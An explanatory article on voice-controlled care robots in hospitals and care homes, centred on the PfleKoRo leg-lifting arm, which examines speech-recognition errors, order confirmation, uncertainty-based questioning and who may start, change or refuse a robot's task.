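# Voice-controlled robots in hospitals and care homes: how much control staff keep when the robot acts unsupervised

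## What does a voice-controlled care robot do, and when does it act unwatched?

A voice-controlled care robot carries out physical tasks in a hospital or care home in response to spoken requests. It may fetch supplies, guide a patient to a treatment room or hold part of a patient's body. Most designs are semi-autonomous, which means the robot carries out a task by itself after a person orders it, but still depends on people for part of the work or the decisions. Giving the order takes a moment, but the task can take minutes, during which the nurse may look away or leave the room.

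The German project PfleKoRo worked on such a robot from 2020 to July 2023, funded by the federal research ministry. The project aimed to relieve nurses of holding and repositioning bedridden patients, according to Universitätsmedizin Halle's *Pflege erleichtern durch kooperierende Robotik*. The engineers put a seven-axis arm, the LBR Med from the robot manufacturer KUKA, on a motorised cart and added a camera and a microphone. _Nutzer*innenorientierung in der Entwicklung eines Roboters für die Pflege_ (Nielsen, 2025) recounts that nurses helped to choose the task. They most wanted help with turning patients onto their side, but holding up a leg for wound care or a compression bandage took them longest. They rejected robotic feeding on ethical grounds. Moving a patient out of bed was beyond the arm's maximum load.

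A short picture story shows the intended use. Sarah, a nurse, has to change the bandage on the lower leg of Mr M., who can hardly help. She says "PfleKo: Lift leg!" The robot uses a camera to find the right place to hold the leg, then keeps it up while Sarah treats the wound and puts on a new bandage. She stays at the bedside throughout, but nobody steers the arm, and her eyes and both hands are busy with the wound.

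One nurse who discussed this scenario in a focus group objected that the robot takes a voice command and then acts on its own, which makes it, "if I'm not stood right next to it, impossible to control". Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues (2022) report the remark among the safety concerns in *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system for nursing*. It came from one participant, who had never used the robot, so it is weak evidence of how common the worry is. The same nurse gave the example of a patient whose muscles resist the movement while the arm carries on and breaks a bone. Another member of the group expected staff to overestimate the technology and rely on it too much. Together, the two remarks describe a plausible accident, in which a nurse trusts the robot enough to walk away and is then too far off when the patient resists.

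### The two interview studies

PfleKoRo's researchers interviewed nurses, patients and relatives in 2021 for two separate purposes, and the numbers are easy to mix up.

In their ethics study, Nielsen and colleagues looked for harm the robot might do, following BS 8611, a British standard for the ethical design of robots. Sixteen nurses, nine from a nursing home and seven from hospitals, met online in three groups for two hours each in May and June. The nurses raised safety themselves; the question guide did not mention it. At the end, each nurse could name up to three issues as the most important. Safety came first with 10 mentions, ahead of the effort of using the robot with eight and its off-putting appearance with five, while privacy got one. The researchers also asked four intensive-care patients and four relatives one open question about bad consequences. These eight people had few worries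 about the robot itself, but six brought up its effect on staffing.

In their requirements study, *User-centered requests for an assistive robotic system in direct nursing care*, Madi, Siebert and colleagues (2025) examined what the robot should be able to do. They held four focus groups, again with 16 nurses, between May and July 2021, and report eight interviews with patients and relatives. An engineer, a nurse and a healthcare researcher turned the wishes into 46 requirements, which 15 of the nurses then rated on a five-point scale. For 36 of the 46, at least 70% of the raters agreed or strongly agreed. The list includes short commands that the robot confirms before it moves and an emergency stop within reach. The prototype takes orders only from qualified nurses. The eight interviews are probably the same ones that Nielsen and colleagues report, since theirs came from interviews with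 a broader purpose and the reported lengths match.

Participants in both studies had to imagine most of what they were judging. For a later survey, *Acceptance of a robotic system for nursing care*, Madi, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) questioned 67 people, including 27 nurses who watched the prototype lift a leg and turn a person in the laboratory in spring 2023. Of all respondents, 86% had no fear that it would endanger patients. Among the nurses, 89% thought that with its help they could do alone what they usually need a colleague for. But none of the nurses operated it, and Nielsen cautions that they saw a well-prepared demonstration in which everything ran smoothly. The pandemic delayed the engineering so much that the project ended before the planned usability tests took place. The focus-group nurse therefore still has no answer, because nobody has measured how well a nurse controls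 this robot from the bedside or from the corridor.

A nurse who works with the arm instead of a colleague has both hands free but loses an observer, which the question behind the 89% figure did not cover. A colleague holding a leg can watch the patient's face and speak up. One nurse in the ethics study gave the example of a wound visible only when the patient turns over, which a human helper would mention and the robot would not. Some nurses at the demonstration also found the arm's movements too slow, and a slow arm gives a busy nurse a reason to start another task while it works.

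### Three kinds of robot, and where the staff are

The importance of watching a robot depends on what it can do to a person. Under direct supervision, a responsible person is close enough to see the robot and intervene at once. Staff within earshot, such as in the next room, can hear a call or an alarm but cannot see what caused it. Staff who are farther away can have at most supervisory control, in which a person sets the goal, checks progress and steps in when needed without steering each movement. Teleoperation differs from supervisory control because a person steers the robot's movements from another place.

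One person loads a delivery robot and another empties it, but it spends most of its working time travelling alone. It can bump into people, block a door or bring the wrong thing, but it cannot take hold of anyone. Hospitals have long used driverless carts, though in large German hospitals these still ran only in separate supply wings in 2022, according to Fraunhofer IPA's *Neuer Roboter für das Gesundheitswesen transportiert Waren bis zum Patientenzimmer* (2022). Newer robots share corridors with people. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026) describes robots that carry specimens to hospital laboratories and move empty beds between floors, and cites a medical assistant at an Indiana cancer centre who used to make 10 to 15 specimen trips a day on foot.

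The most detailed figures come from Moscow, where six delivery robots have worked in two hospitals since March 2026. They made 4,590 deliveries in three months, most of them for laboratories, according to *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (2026), a report by the city's news agency, Агентство городских новостей «Москва». The city also credits them with saving almost 3,000 hours of staff time. That would be nearly 40 minutes per delivery, which seems high for an average trip of less than half a kilometre.

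Robots that talk to people and guide them work closer to patients, usually with staff within earshot. The main risks are that the robot gives a wrong answer or that a request for help reaches nobody. German hospitals already use the humanoid robot Pepper to inform and entertain patients and visitors, and the robotic seal Paro is meant for people with dementia. A children's hospital in Munich is testing "Helga", which measures vital signs in children with concussion, according to the health-industry portal Gesundheitsindustrie BW.

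Since April 2026, the Maugeri hospital in Milan has been testing Alter-Ego, a 1.2-metre humanoid on two wheels, in a department for people with ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. The robot asks patients how they are, takes their pain score on a chest screen and sends it to the ward's nurses. At first an operator steered it remotely, but it was due to run autonomously from July, according to an Agence France-Presse story published by CR Hoy, *Hospital en Milán prueba un robot para apoyar a los sanitarios* (2026). The University of Pisa, which developed it with the Italian Institute of Technology, lists guiding patients and giving basic information among the robot's semi-autonomous and autonomous tasks. For remote visits, a clinician wears a headset and works the robot's hands with a joystick. A neurologist at the hospital told the news agency that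 nobody had considered letting the robot give out pills.

Robots that touch or lift patients can injure them directly if something goes wrong, and these designs assume a nurse at the bedside. PfleKoRo is one such robot. The forerunners that Madi and colleagues name include RIBA and Robear, humanoids built to lift patients, RoNA, a nursing assistant for transfers, and ROBERT, an arm for rehabilitation exercises. Nielsen judges robots for hands-on care to be the furthest from everyday use, though there are exceptions. In a long-term study of a care facility by Kato and colleagues (2023), which Nielsen cites, two carers handled 60% of patient transfers before a transfer robot arrived and none eleven months later.

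At present, robots work far from staff only when they cannot do much to a patient, and a nurse stays next to the ones that can. Some current projects would relax this arrangement. The Workerbot9, already in series production, is to get a gripper arm so that it can open cupboards and drawers and bring supplies to the patient's room, according to Müller's *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten* (November 2026). Its developers, who include the Berlin university hospital Charité, also plan for it to read stories to patients and measure heart and breathing rates without contact.

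Robots that do physical work on spoken orders are still found mainly in laboratories. Apart from PfleKoRo, the clearest example is KIRA-med, a voice-controlled assistant for routine ward tasks that the Technical University of Munich (TUM) is developing. RoMi, the subject of *Nurses’ Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care*, is also a prototype, intended for information and errands. IFAF Berlin's *Robo4Care*, the outline of a project that began in January 2026, attributes the fact that exoskeletons and assistive robots hardly reach everyday care to poor integration and too little testing. In Health Data Management's *VA innovation chief says rural hospitals need robots their own staff can maintain* (2026), the innovation chief of the US Department of Veterans Affairs named repair capacity and repeatable performance as the obstacles to adoption.

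### Five abilities that make up control

Staff can have some kinds of control over a robot and lack others, although the focus-group nurse spoke of control as something one either has or lacks. A nurse may be able to stop a robot without knowing what it is doing, or follow its progress on a screen without being able to change anything. Control is more usefully divided into five abilities: to order, to know, to correct, to stop and to refuse. Ethicists and lawyers set a further standard, meaningful human control, under which a system must respond to the relevant human reasons and its actions must be traceable to a person who understands it and answers for it.

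A voice order usually starts with a wake phrase, which signals that the next words are meant for the robot; Sarah's is "PfleKo". Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text. In some newer designs, a language model, an AI system trained on text and sometimes on audio and images, turns the request into a robot task. Others use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Some robots will not need an order for each task. The Workerbot9 is meant to check stocks by camera and fetch whatever is missing, so a person makes the decision earlier, when setting the rule.

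At the bedside, a nurse can easily tell what is happening because the arm, the leg and the patient's face are in view. Further away, staff know only what the robot reports. The leader of the Moscow delivery project said in Агентство городских новостей «Москва»'s *Роботы-доставщики помогают московским врачам уделять больше времени пациентам* that his team was still making delivery status clearer to staff. PfleKoRo's design has no internet connection and deletes its live data immediately after use, which protects privacy but also means that nobody can check afterwards what the camera captured.

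Correcting a robot means changing a task already under way, for instance by asking for the leg to be a little lower. How much users can correct depends on the robot's level of autonomy, a step on a scale based on which decisions and actions are left to the machine. How users can correct the robot immediately and at any time is an open research question, according to TUM.

There are several ways to stop a robot. A person operates an emergency stop, which overrides all other controls and halts hazardous motion. The robot triggers a protective stop itself when its sensors detect a hazard. A hold-to-run switch lets the robot move only while someone keeps the switch pressed, so that person cannot leave the room. Each of these should bring the robot to a safe state, in which nobody comes to harm. Standing still is usually safe for a delivery robot, but it may not be for an arm that is holding up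 a patient's leg.

Before any of this, staff must be able to refuse to use the robot, and that depends more on the employer than on the machine. Participants in the requirements study would not use the robot with patients who are confused, anxious or dying, which assumes that nurses are free to decide. A nurse in the ethics study expected managers to pressure staff into using an expensive purchase. A care home could also remove the choice less openly, by planning shifts on the assumption that one nurse and a robot can do the work of two nurses. A nurse who then refused to use the robot would have no colleague to call.

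## How does a spoken instruction become movement, and where does it fail?

When Sarah says "PfleKo: Lift leg!", software has to turn a second or two of sound into a movement of the arm. It does this in steps, and each step uses only the output of the one before, so an early mistake can look like a valid order later on. The table follows her order through a typical design.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can go wrong |
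|---|---|---|---|
| Wake phrase | Continuous sound from the microphone | A signal to start listening | The robot misses its name or reacts to a similar sound |
| Speech recognition | The sound after the wake phrase | Text, such as "lift leg" | Words are missing, wrong or invented |
| Choice of task | The text | A task with its details: lift, which leg, how high | The software picks the wrong task or guesses a missing detail |
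| Checks | The proposed task | Acceptance, rejection or a question | A wrong task satisfies every rule |
| Movement | The accepted task and camera images | Commands to the motors | The arm misses the leg or supports it in the wrong place |

Some designs merge steps. A language model that accepts audio, for instance, can recognise the words and choose the task in one go.

### Getting the robot's attention

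A wake-phrase detector is a small program that continuously compares incoming sound with one stored phrase. Engineers can make a given detector more lenient so that it misses fewer nurses who mumble the phrase through a mask, but it then activates more often when somebody says something similar, and the robot treats the next words as an order. Making the detector stricter has the opposite effect.

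PfleKoRo's participants worried about false alarms. One nurse told Madi and colleagues that there would be a problem "if someone simply speaks in the room" and the robot picked it up. The participants wanted the robot to have a name, so the researchers required that a distinct name activate it. Staff could still activate the robot by mistake when talking about it. For example, "PfleKo can lift the leg later" contains both the name and something close to a command.

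A closing word is another safeguard. Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues (2025), in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, built a robot arm that acts on an instruction only if it ends with "execute". In an earlier version, the system sent the order after three seconds of silence. A ward robot could require both a name and a closing word, though every order would then take longer to say.

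Some people have trouble saying the wake phrase. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, analysed recordings of older adults reading commands to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. They excluded two people with dementia who had so much trouble with the wake word that the system captured very few of their commands. The researchers recommend a button as an alternative. A wake phrase also does not identify the speaker, so a visitor who knows it can wake the robot unless the robot also checks who is speaking.

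### How well software recognises speech on a ward

The usual measure of speech recognition errors is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the person said. For Mandarin, researchers count characters instead.

Speech recognition systems now make very few errors in good conditions. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eleven current systems in October and November 2026. No system's error rate exceeded 2.5% when 107 people read a familiar passage in a studio. On recordings of audiobook sentences picked up by a distant microphone in a room with several people talking, error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, mostly because the systems left out words.

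That result matters for PfleKoRo, whose nurses wanted the microphone on the robot's trolley because one worn on the body would be another thing to disinfect. They also wanted the trolley at the foot of the bed or on the side opposite the nurse. The microphone would then pick up Sarah's voice from across the bed, along with the voices of everyone else in the room.

Quiet speech, for instance on a night shift, is a separate difficulty. When the same 107 people whispered the passage, the systems' error rates ranged from about 1% to 32%. For the system with the highest rate, the main cause was a small speech detector that runs before the recognition model and discards whatever it classifies as silence. A detector of this kind also raised the error rate of one widely used model, OpenAI's Whisper, from 10.1% to 51.4% on a smaller set of whispered messages. A hospital that buys a robot because of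 its speech model's reputation could easily overlook the detector.

Measurements from working hospital rooms are rarer. *Development and multi-center evaluation of domain-adapted speech recognition for human-AI teaming* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 600 recordings of six doctors dictating in Mandarin during endoscopies. The best general-purpose system got 20.5% of the characters wrong, but only 9.1% on computer-generated speech with simulated room noise, so adding noise to clean audio seems a poor substitute for recording in a real room. Training the system on endoscopy reports reduced character errors across five hospitals only from 16.2% to 15.0%, but raised the share of medical terms it got right from 62% to 84%. A robot with twenty commands has an easier job than a dictation system, and would probably gain even more from training on its own vocabulary.

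Speech recognition can also be inaccurate when speakers wear masks or have a strong dialect, or when the room is noisy. *HoLLiECares* (Schneider, Brünett and colleagues, 2024) reports these problems from tests in two German hospitals, where 22 nurses used a multi-purpose care robot's speech software to document artificial wounds. The software also could not separate several conversations in the same room. The paper gives no error rates, so the extent of these problems is unclear.

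A PfleKoRo nurse worried about foreign accents and said that more than half of the people on her ward came from other countries. Cohn and colleagues cite earlier research in which accuracy varied with the speaker's first language. Offering several languages could help, but the nurses who rated PfleKoRo's requirements were divided on it. It can also fail when a speaker switches between languages, which staff would hardly expect. Mansoor and colleagues played recordings that switched between English and another language. With only English selected, three of the systems lost the part in the other language in 86% to 99% of the recordings. Selecting both languages reduced this to between 33% and 46%. A robot might therefore not react to a nurse who switches to her first language in a hurry.

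For robots that take requests from patients, age and illness matter more than accent. Whisper's largest version had an error rate of 8.6% on older people's spontaneous speech in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026). Cohn and colleagues tested smaller versions that run on a laptop and found average error rates of about 12% for 30 older adults without cognitive impairment and 32% for 25 with dementia. The gap between the two groups was widest for commands that control devices, such as switching on a light. The participants read prepared sentences, so the researchers expect worse results when speakers choose their own words.

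Recognition errors were more common with quieter voices. In *WhisperD* (2025), Whisper returned nothing when a person with dementia spoke softly, and invented text when it could not make out the words. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) reports that stuttering, slurred speech and diseases that destroy nerve cells also make recognition much worse. These diseases include ALS, which affects patients who are trying out Alter-Ego in Milan.

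A word error rate also doesn't show which words are wrong. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added noise to 272 simulated consultations and had a language model write clinical notes from the transcripts. Steady background noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, yet nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes. In one example "I don't see" a rash lost its "don't", and in another three or four flights of stairs became three or four steps. A one-word error can change an order to a robot just as easily. Missing "please" makes no difference, but if the software hears "left" as "right", the arm reaches for the wrong leg.

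### From words to a task

The simplest way to choose a task is to compare the recognised text with a fixed list of phrases and ignore everything else. Engineers can test every entry, and staff who remember the wording can know exactly what the robot will do. According to *Framework for Integrating Large Language Models with a Robotic Health Attendant* (2024), earlier care robots such as Hobbit and Lio work with fixed protocols of this kind.

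The HoLLiECares developers tried a more flexible method, storing sample sentences with their meanings so that the software would recognise "Is this correct?" as another way of asking "Am I doing this right?" The samples still proved too rigid in tests with patients, and Schneider and colleagues write that one would now use a large language model. The robotic health attendant in *Framework for Integrating Large Language Models with a Robotic Health Attendant* uses ChatGPT to turn conversation and written care instructions into robot actions. It carried out both single actions and longer sequences in a simulated patient room.

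With a language model, Sarah could say "hold his leg up a bit while I do this" and the robot would probably interpret it correctly. But when a request is unclear, a language model still tends to produce a plausible task, and staff may not notice in time that the arm is doing the wrong thing. A robot limited to a fixed list of commands usually fails by doing nothing, which is annoying but easier to notice. Of the nurses who rated PfleKoRo's requirement for short commands, 87% strongly agreed with it, and they may well be right about hands-on care. A short list also suits colleagues who speak German as a second language, since they need to pronounce only a few phrases well.

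### VoiceGuard: the model proposes, rules decide

A design can accept free-form speech without giving the language model direct control of the motors. In *VoiceGuard*, Xiao and Cossovich (2026) built such a system for a small wheelchair-mounted arm that brings objects to people who have difficulty reaching for them. Audio goes to Google's language model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite only after a detector on the device picks up the phrase "Hey Rudi". The model accepts sound directly, which avoids the errors that a separate transcription step makes on short commands.

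The model has to answer by filling in a structured request with six fields. For "bring the cup up so I can drink", it enters the cup as the target and a position at the user's mouth as the destination. It also records a transcript so that people can examine the decision later. A remark to a caregiver should produce no request at all. A simple rule-based program then makes five checks, in this order:

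1. The function and its fields match the fixed format.
2. The target and destination are present and unambiguous.
3. A trained movement exists for the task, and the task is authorised.
4. The controller is ready, the target is visible and no interruption is active.
5. Step size, speed and reach stay within set limits.

If the target or destination is missing or unclear, the robot asks for it. For example, if the user says "Bring that", the robot asks aloud for the name of the object. If a request fails for any other reason, the system rejects it and the robot does not move. The system logs every request and its outcome. Once a request passes, the program replaces it with the fixed sentence on which the developers trained that movement, so the user's own words never reach the model that drives the arm. The developers trained each movement on 50 demonstrations in which a person steered the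 arm. Spoken stop commands bypass the language model.

These checks would catch the gap in Sarah's order, because "lift leg" does not say which leg. They would miss a misheard word, because they can test whether a request is well formed and feasible but not whether it matches what the nurse meant. If she says "left" and the model interprets it as "right", all five checks pass, since the request is complete, the right leg is in view and the speed is within limits.

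Sangchai and colleagues' arm has a similar weakness. In one version, a formal planner finds no solution if the language model sets an impossible goal, but it will still produce a plan for an achievable goal that nobody wanted. Their design therefore shows the plan to the user for approval before the arm moves.

VoiceGuard handled 55 of 60 utterances correctly. Forty were supported requests, ten phrasings for each of four tasks, and the other 20 were ambiguous or not meant for the robot. The first author spoke all of them in a laboratory. With so few trials, the true error rate for that speaker could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 18%. The paper does not break down the five errors, so an unnecessary question counts the same as a request for the wrong object, although only the wrong request could send the arm to the wrong place.

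In a separate test, the arm completed 16 of 20 deliveries. Most failures were missed grasps, and success varied with lighting and background. If both rates held in use, roughly 73% of requests would end in a completed delivery. Xiao and Cossovich present these results as preliminary, and their study with wheelchair users is still under ethics review.

### From errors per command to errors per shift

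Speech recognition looks more accurate when measured by word than by command. Sangchai and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 0.979 for three people speaking 30 commands. This figure appears to be per word, because their results table counts the correct words in each sentence. Of the 87 readings in the table, 10 (11.5%) contained at least one wrong word. The errors occurred only in the longer instructions, which is another reason to use the short commands that PfleKoRo's nurses wanted. Not every wrong word changes the task, so 11.5% is an upper estimate of how often errors would have changed what the arm did.

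Suppose a ward nurse uses the leg-lifting arm for ten dressing changes in a shift and gives it four orders each time, for a total of 40 orders. If each order independently goes wrong with probability *p*, the expected number of errors is 40 × *p*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁰.

| Error rate per order | Expected errors per shift | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 4% |
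| 1% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 8.3%, as in the test by Xiao and Cossovich | 3.3 | 97% |
| 11.5%, as in the readings by Sangchai and colleagues | 4.6 | 99% |

Even if it misunderstood only 0.1% of orders, a robot that takes 40 orders in each of three daily shifts would misunderstand about 44 a year. Most of these errors would probably be harmless, such as an order that the robot ignores and the nurse repeats. But having to repeat orders is also a problem. A patient's relative in the PfleKoRo interviews compared it to a car navigation system that fails to understand five times in a row, and thought a robot like that would not work.

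The calculation also assumes that errors occur at random, but in practice they cluster around particular people. One system in Mansoor and colleagues' whispering test had an average error rate of 11.5%, but for 20 of the 107 speakers the rate was 20% or more. On a ward, a few nurses might have trouble every day while their colleagues rarely do.

### Confirming an order

One PfleKoRo nurse suggested that the robot could repeat an order "just to be on the safe side". Sarah could then catch the mistake that VoiceGuard's rules let through, because she knows which leg she meant. If she noticed nine out of ten misunderstandings, an error rate of 8.3% would lead to one wrong movement every three shifts instead of more than three per shift. Nobody has measured how many she would notice.

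A confirmation such as "Lifting the right leg, yes?" gives the nurse something to check, while a beep or "OK" only shows that the robot heard something. Computing time is hardly an obstacle, because the systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested typically delivered the final text less than 0.8 seconds after the speaker finished. Attention is a bigger problem, because a nurse who has confirmed 39 correct orders may well say yes to the fortieth without listening.

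People can also ignore spoken feedback. When HoLLiECares guided patients through exercises, most copied the animated figure on the screen and ignored the voice correcting them. The developers had to dim the picture to make people listen. Madi and colleagues suggest using both sound and a visual signal. While looking at the wound, Sarah could see a light on the arm but might not see a screen on the trolley.

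PfleKoRo's participants also wanted a second way to operate the robot, such as a touchscreen, something like a joystick or an arm that yields when pushed. Any of these would help a nurse whose accent the software handles badly. But staff would lose the main attraction of voice control, which is not having to put anything down. To use one, Sarah would have to interrupt the dressing change and perhaps replace her gloves.

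### When should the robot ask?

Confirming every order is tiresome, so a robot might ask for confirmation only when it is unsure. That requires a usable measure of uncertainty. Language models can assign probabilities to possible answers, but answers given a 90% probability may be right much less than 90% of the time.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, dealt with this by using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into a set of answers with a known success rate. It works as follows for a robot that has to choose an action:

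1. The language model receives the order and a description of the scene. It lists possible actions, including "none of these", and gives each a probability.
2. Beforehand, the developers collect *N* example orders for which people have marked the correct action. Each example gets a calibration score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct action. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
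3. The developers choose a tolerated error rate ε and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold *q* is the score at position (*N* + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.
4. For a new order, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks for help.

With 19 example orders and a tolerated error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 18th-lowest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.30. When Sarah says "lift leg", the model assigns a probability of 0.48 to lifting the left leg, 0.41 to lifting the right leg, 0.06 to lowering a leg and 0.05 to "none of these". The robot keeps the first two actions and asks, "Left or right?"

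If the developers had tolerated 20% errors, the threshold would have been the 16th score, say 0.55. The robot would then keep only actions rated at least 0.45. Only the left leg would remain, and the arm would lift it without asking. How often the robot asks therefore depends on the error rate its developers chose before it arrived on the ward.

If ε is 10%, the method guarantees that the correct action is in the set at least 90% of the time. This holds for any language model, however inaccurate its probabilities are. A poor model produces larger sets and more questions. But the guarantee has several gaps for hands-on care.

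A promised error rate of 10% is an average over all orders. If 80% of orders come from nurses whom the system understands 95% of the time, and 20% from nurses whom it understands 70% of the time, the overall error rate is exactly 10%, but the second group's is 30%. The example orders used to set the system's threshold must also resemble those in daily use, so a threshold set in a quiet laboratory may not hold on a ward at visiting time.

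A smaller error rate requires more examples. The calculation in step 3 needs at least 9 examples for ε = 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, the calculated position lies beyond the end of the list, so the robot has to keep every action and always ask.

Ren and colleagues started from written instructions, so their guarantee does not cover speech recognition errors, such as a recogniser confidently turning "left" into "right". Developers could include such errors by calibrating with recordings made through the robot's own microphone, but the robot would then ask more questions. The guarantee also does not cover the movement itself, so it would not have prevented VoiceGuard's missed grasps, and it holds only if the person who answers the robot's question gives the right answer.

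Later work has reduced some of these weaknesses. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) gave the language model worked examples of how to reason about unclear requests, so it asked fewer unnecessary questions at the same guaranteed success rate. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used occasional human feedback to adjust the threshold during operation as conditions changed. Neither study took place on a ward. TUM still lists the amount, timing and feedback of spoken interaction among the open research questions for its ward assistant KIRA-med.

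The timing of a robot's questions matters most if the nurse intends to leave. If it asks "Left or right?" while she is at the bedside, she can answer in a second or two. If it asks halfway through the task, when the patient's leg is already in the air and the nurse is in the next room, only the patient may hear it.

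## Who may give the robot orders?

When the robot asks "Left or right?", the patient, a visitor or the person in the next bed can answer, and speech recognition produces the same text whoever speaks. Xiao and Cossovich point out that the microphone on their wheelchair arm picks up a caregiver's speech as easily as the user's. One of VoiceGuard's five checks tests whether the task is authorised, but none establishes who asked for it.

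Recognising a request correctly does not show that the speaker had the right to make it. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that act on speech, therefore treats authorisation as a separate step. A ward robot would need a written rule like the one in *From Intent to Action* (2026), a test of language models on voice commands in cars. Under that rule, a command should run only if the car has the necessary function, the request is clear, the speaker has authority and the car's current state allows the action. Before a ward can apply such a rule, somebody has to decide who has authority to give the robot orders.

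### Starting, changing and refusing a task

The person who may start a lift need not be the only one who may change or refuse it. For the leg-lifting arm, a hospital could divide authority like this:

| Person | Start a lift | Change a lift | Refuse a lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse treating the patient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor or second nurse | After a handover | After a handover | Yes |
| Trainee | With the nurse present | With the nurse present | Yes |
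| Patient | No | Only to ask for a lower or slower lift | Yes |
| Relative | No | No | Can object; the nurse then asks the patient |
| Remote operator | At the bedside nurse's request | With the bedside nurse's agreement | Yes, for instance if the camera view is poor |
| Supplier's technician | No | No | Yes, if there is a fault |

A delivery robot needs fewer rules because the main harm from an unauthorised order is a wasted trip. A ward could therefore let almost anyone call the robot, as long as only staff can open its drawers.

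Some orders change settings that the robot keeps after the task ends. A PfleKoRo nurse suggested that the robot could store a patient's details and preferred working height for next time. A trainee who changed the stored height would then also affect the next nurse's lift. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a study of a healthcare robot shared by a family, describes the same risk at home, where relatives may change settings without the user noticing, and calls for access controls.

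### Nurses only, or patients too?

PfleKoRo's researchers asked the eight patients and relatives in their requirements study who should operate the robot. One patient and one relative wanted patients to operate it themselves and be able to switch it off in an emergency. The relative argued that patients notice what is comfortable and that "the nurse can't always really judge that". Others did not want anyone without professional training to operate it. The developers decided to let only qualified nurses operate the robot, and Madi and colleagues support this decision with the recommendation in earlier reviews that nurses keep full control.

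Nursing staff disagree about who should control care robots. *Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 studies from residential care for older people. In two of them, staff wanted ultimate control for themselves, mainly to keep residents safe. In others, they worried more about residents' autonomy and dignity. The evidence is limited because eight of the studies included fewer than ten nursing staff, and most participants were judging robots that did not exist yet.

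The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The relative's argument is about comfort during the lift and the patient's is about emergencies, and neither requires that a patient be able to start the arm. A nurse could keep sole authority to start it, while the patient could ask for a lower position or call off the lift. Staff in six of the reviewed studies suggested an emergency shut-off button to increase both autonomy and safety. Who may trigger a stop also depends on what happens to the leg afterwards.

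There is also no apparent way to enforce PfleKoRo's restriction. Six of the 46 requirements deal with voice control, and none requires the robot to recognise who is speaking.

### When the patient says no

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked 23 residents, carers, therapists, relatives and bystanders in a nursing home about a planned robot. It would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk with them to the therapy room. All groups agreed that a resident's refusal should override the robot's task. Everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try persuasion first, and therapists wanted it to tell them about any refusal so they could step in.

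Many patients would probably refuse a lifting robot too. In the later acceptance survey by Madi and colleagues, only 15 of the 20 patients said they would use PfleKoRo or agree to its use.

Suppose Sarah orders a lift and the robot asks, "Lifting the right leg, yes?" Before she can answer, Mr M. says "No." If the robot accepts an answer from anyone, it cancels the lift, as it should. But it would also have started the lift if he had said "Yes", although he has no authority to start it. If the robot accepts answers only from Sarah, it ignores his "No" and lifts his leg as soon as she confirms.

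A safer rule is for the robot to accept "yes" only from Sarah but "no" from anyone. It will then cancel some lifts needlessly, for example when Mr M. says "No, go ahead" or the patient in the next bed is arguing on the phone, and Sarah will have to repeat the order once each time.

After the cancellation, Sarah has to find out what Mr M. meant. If he is in pain, he may need a painkiller before anyone moves the leg. If the arm frightens him, a colleague could hold the leg instead. He may also be refusing the dressing change altogether, and then replacing the robot does not help. If he agrees after all, Sarah should have to give a new order, because otherwise the robot might resume the old one while they are still talking.

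The carers in Zhong and Schmiedel's study made an exception for safety. They did not want residents who cannot judge the danger to walk back from therapy alone. That exception does not apply well to a leg lift, because a patient who refuses the lift stays in bed, and overruling him means a machine moves his body against his will. An untreated wound can become dangerous, but staff usually have time to talk to him or fetch a colleague.

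Some patients cannot say no, or say it too quietly for the software. PfleKoRo's requirements therefore include a stop when the robot detects a sudden or defensive movement. Unlike speech, this signal leaves no doubt about who is objecting, because the arm is holding the patient's leg. A cramp could also trigger the stop, but the arm should stop in that case anyway.

### How to tell speakers apart

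A voice profile is a numerical description of how someone's voice sounds. Each nurse records a few sentences, and software calculates a profile from them. When someone gives an order, the software compares the new recording with the stored profiles and accepts the speaker if the match is close enough. As with the wake phrase, a stricter threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects more nurses.

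Short commands make it harder to recognise who is speaking, because "Lift leg" lasts only about a second. Masks, colds and people talking over each other also change the sound. An agency nurse on her first shift has no voice profile. If the software rejected 3% of genuine orders, a nurse who gives 40 orders per shift would have about one rejected each shift. The hospital would also have to store the profiles, whereas PfleKoRo deletes its live data after use. Even without profiles, residents and carers can find continuous listening intrusive, according to *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026).

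A simpler method is to have nurses wear radio badges. The robot accepts orders only while it detects a badge within, say, two metres. But the badge only shows that a nurse is nearby, so the robot could accept an order from a patient while the nurse leans over him. Staff can also lend a badge to a colleague or leave it in a jacket on a chair.

Sarah pairs a wristband or phone with the robot and presses a button on the device before each order. This links the order to her more reliably than a badge does, but she needs a free hand. If she is called to an emergency and forgets to disconnect, the robot still takes orders only from her device, so the colleague who takes over at the bedside cannot make it lower the leg.

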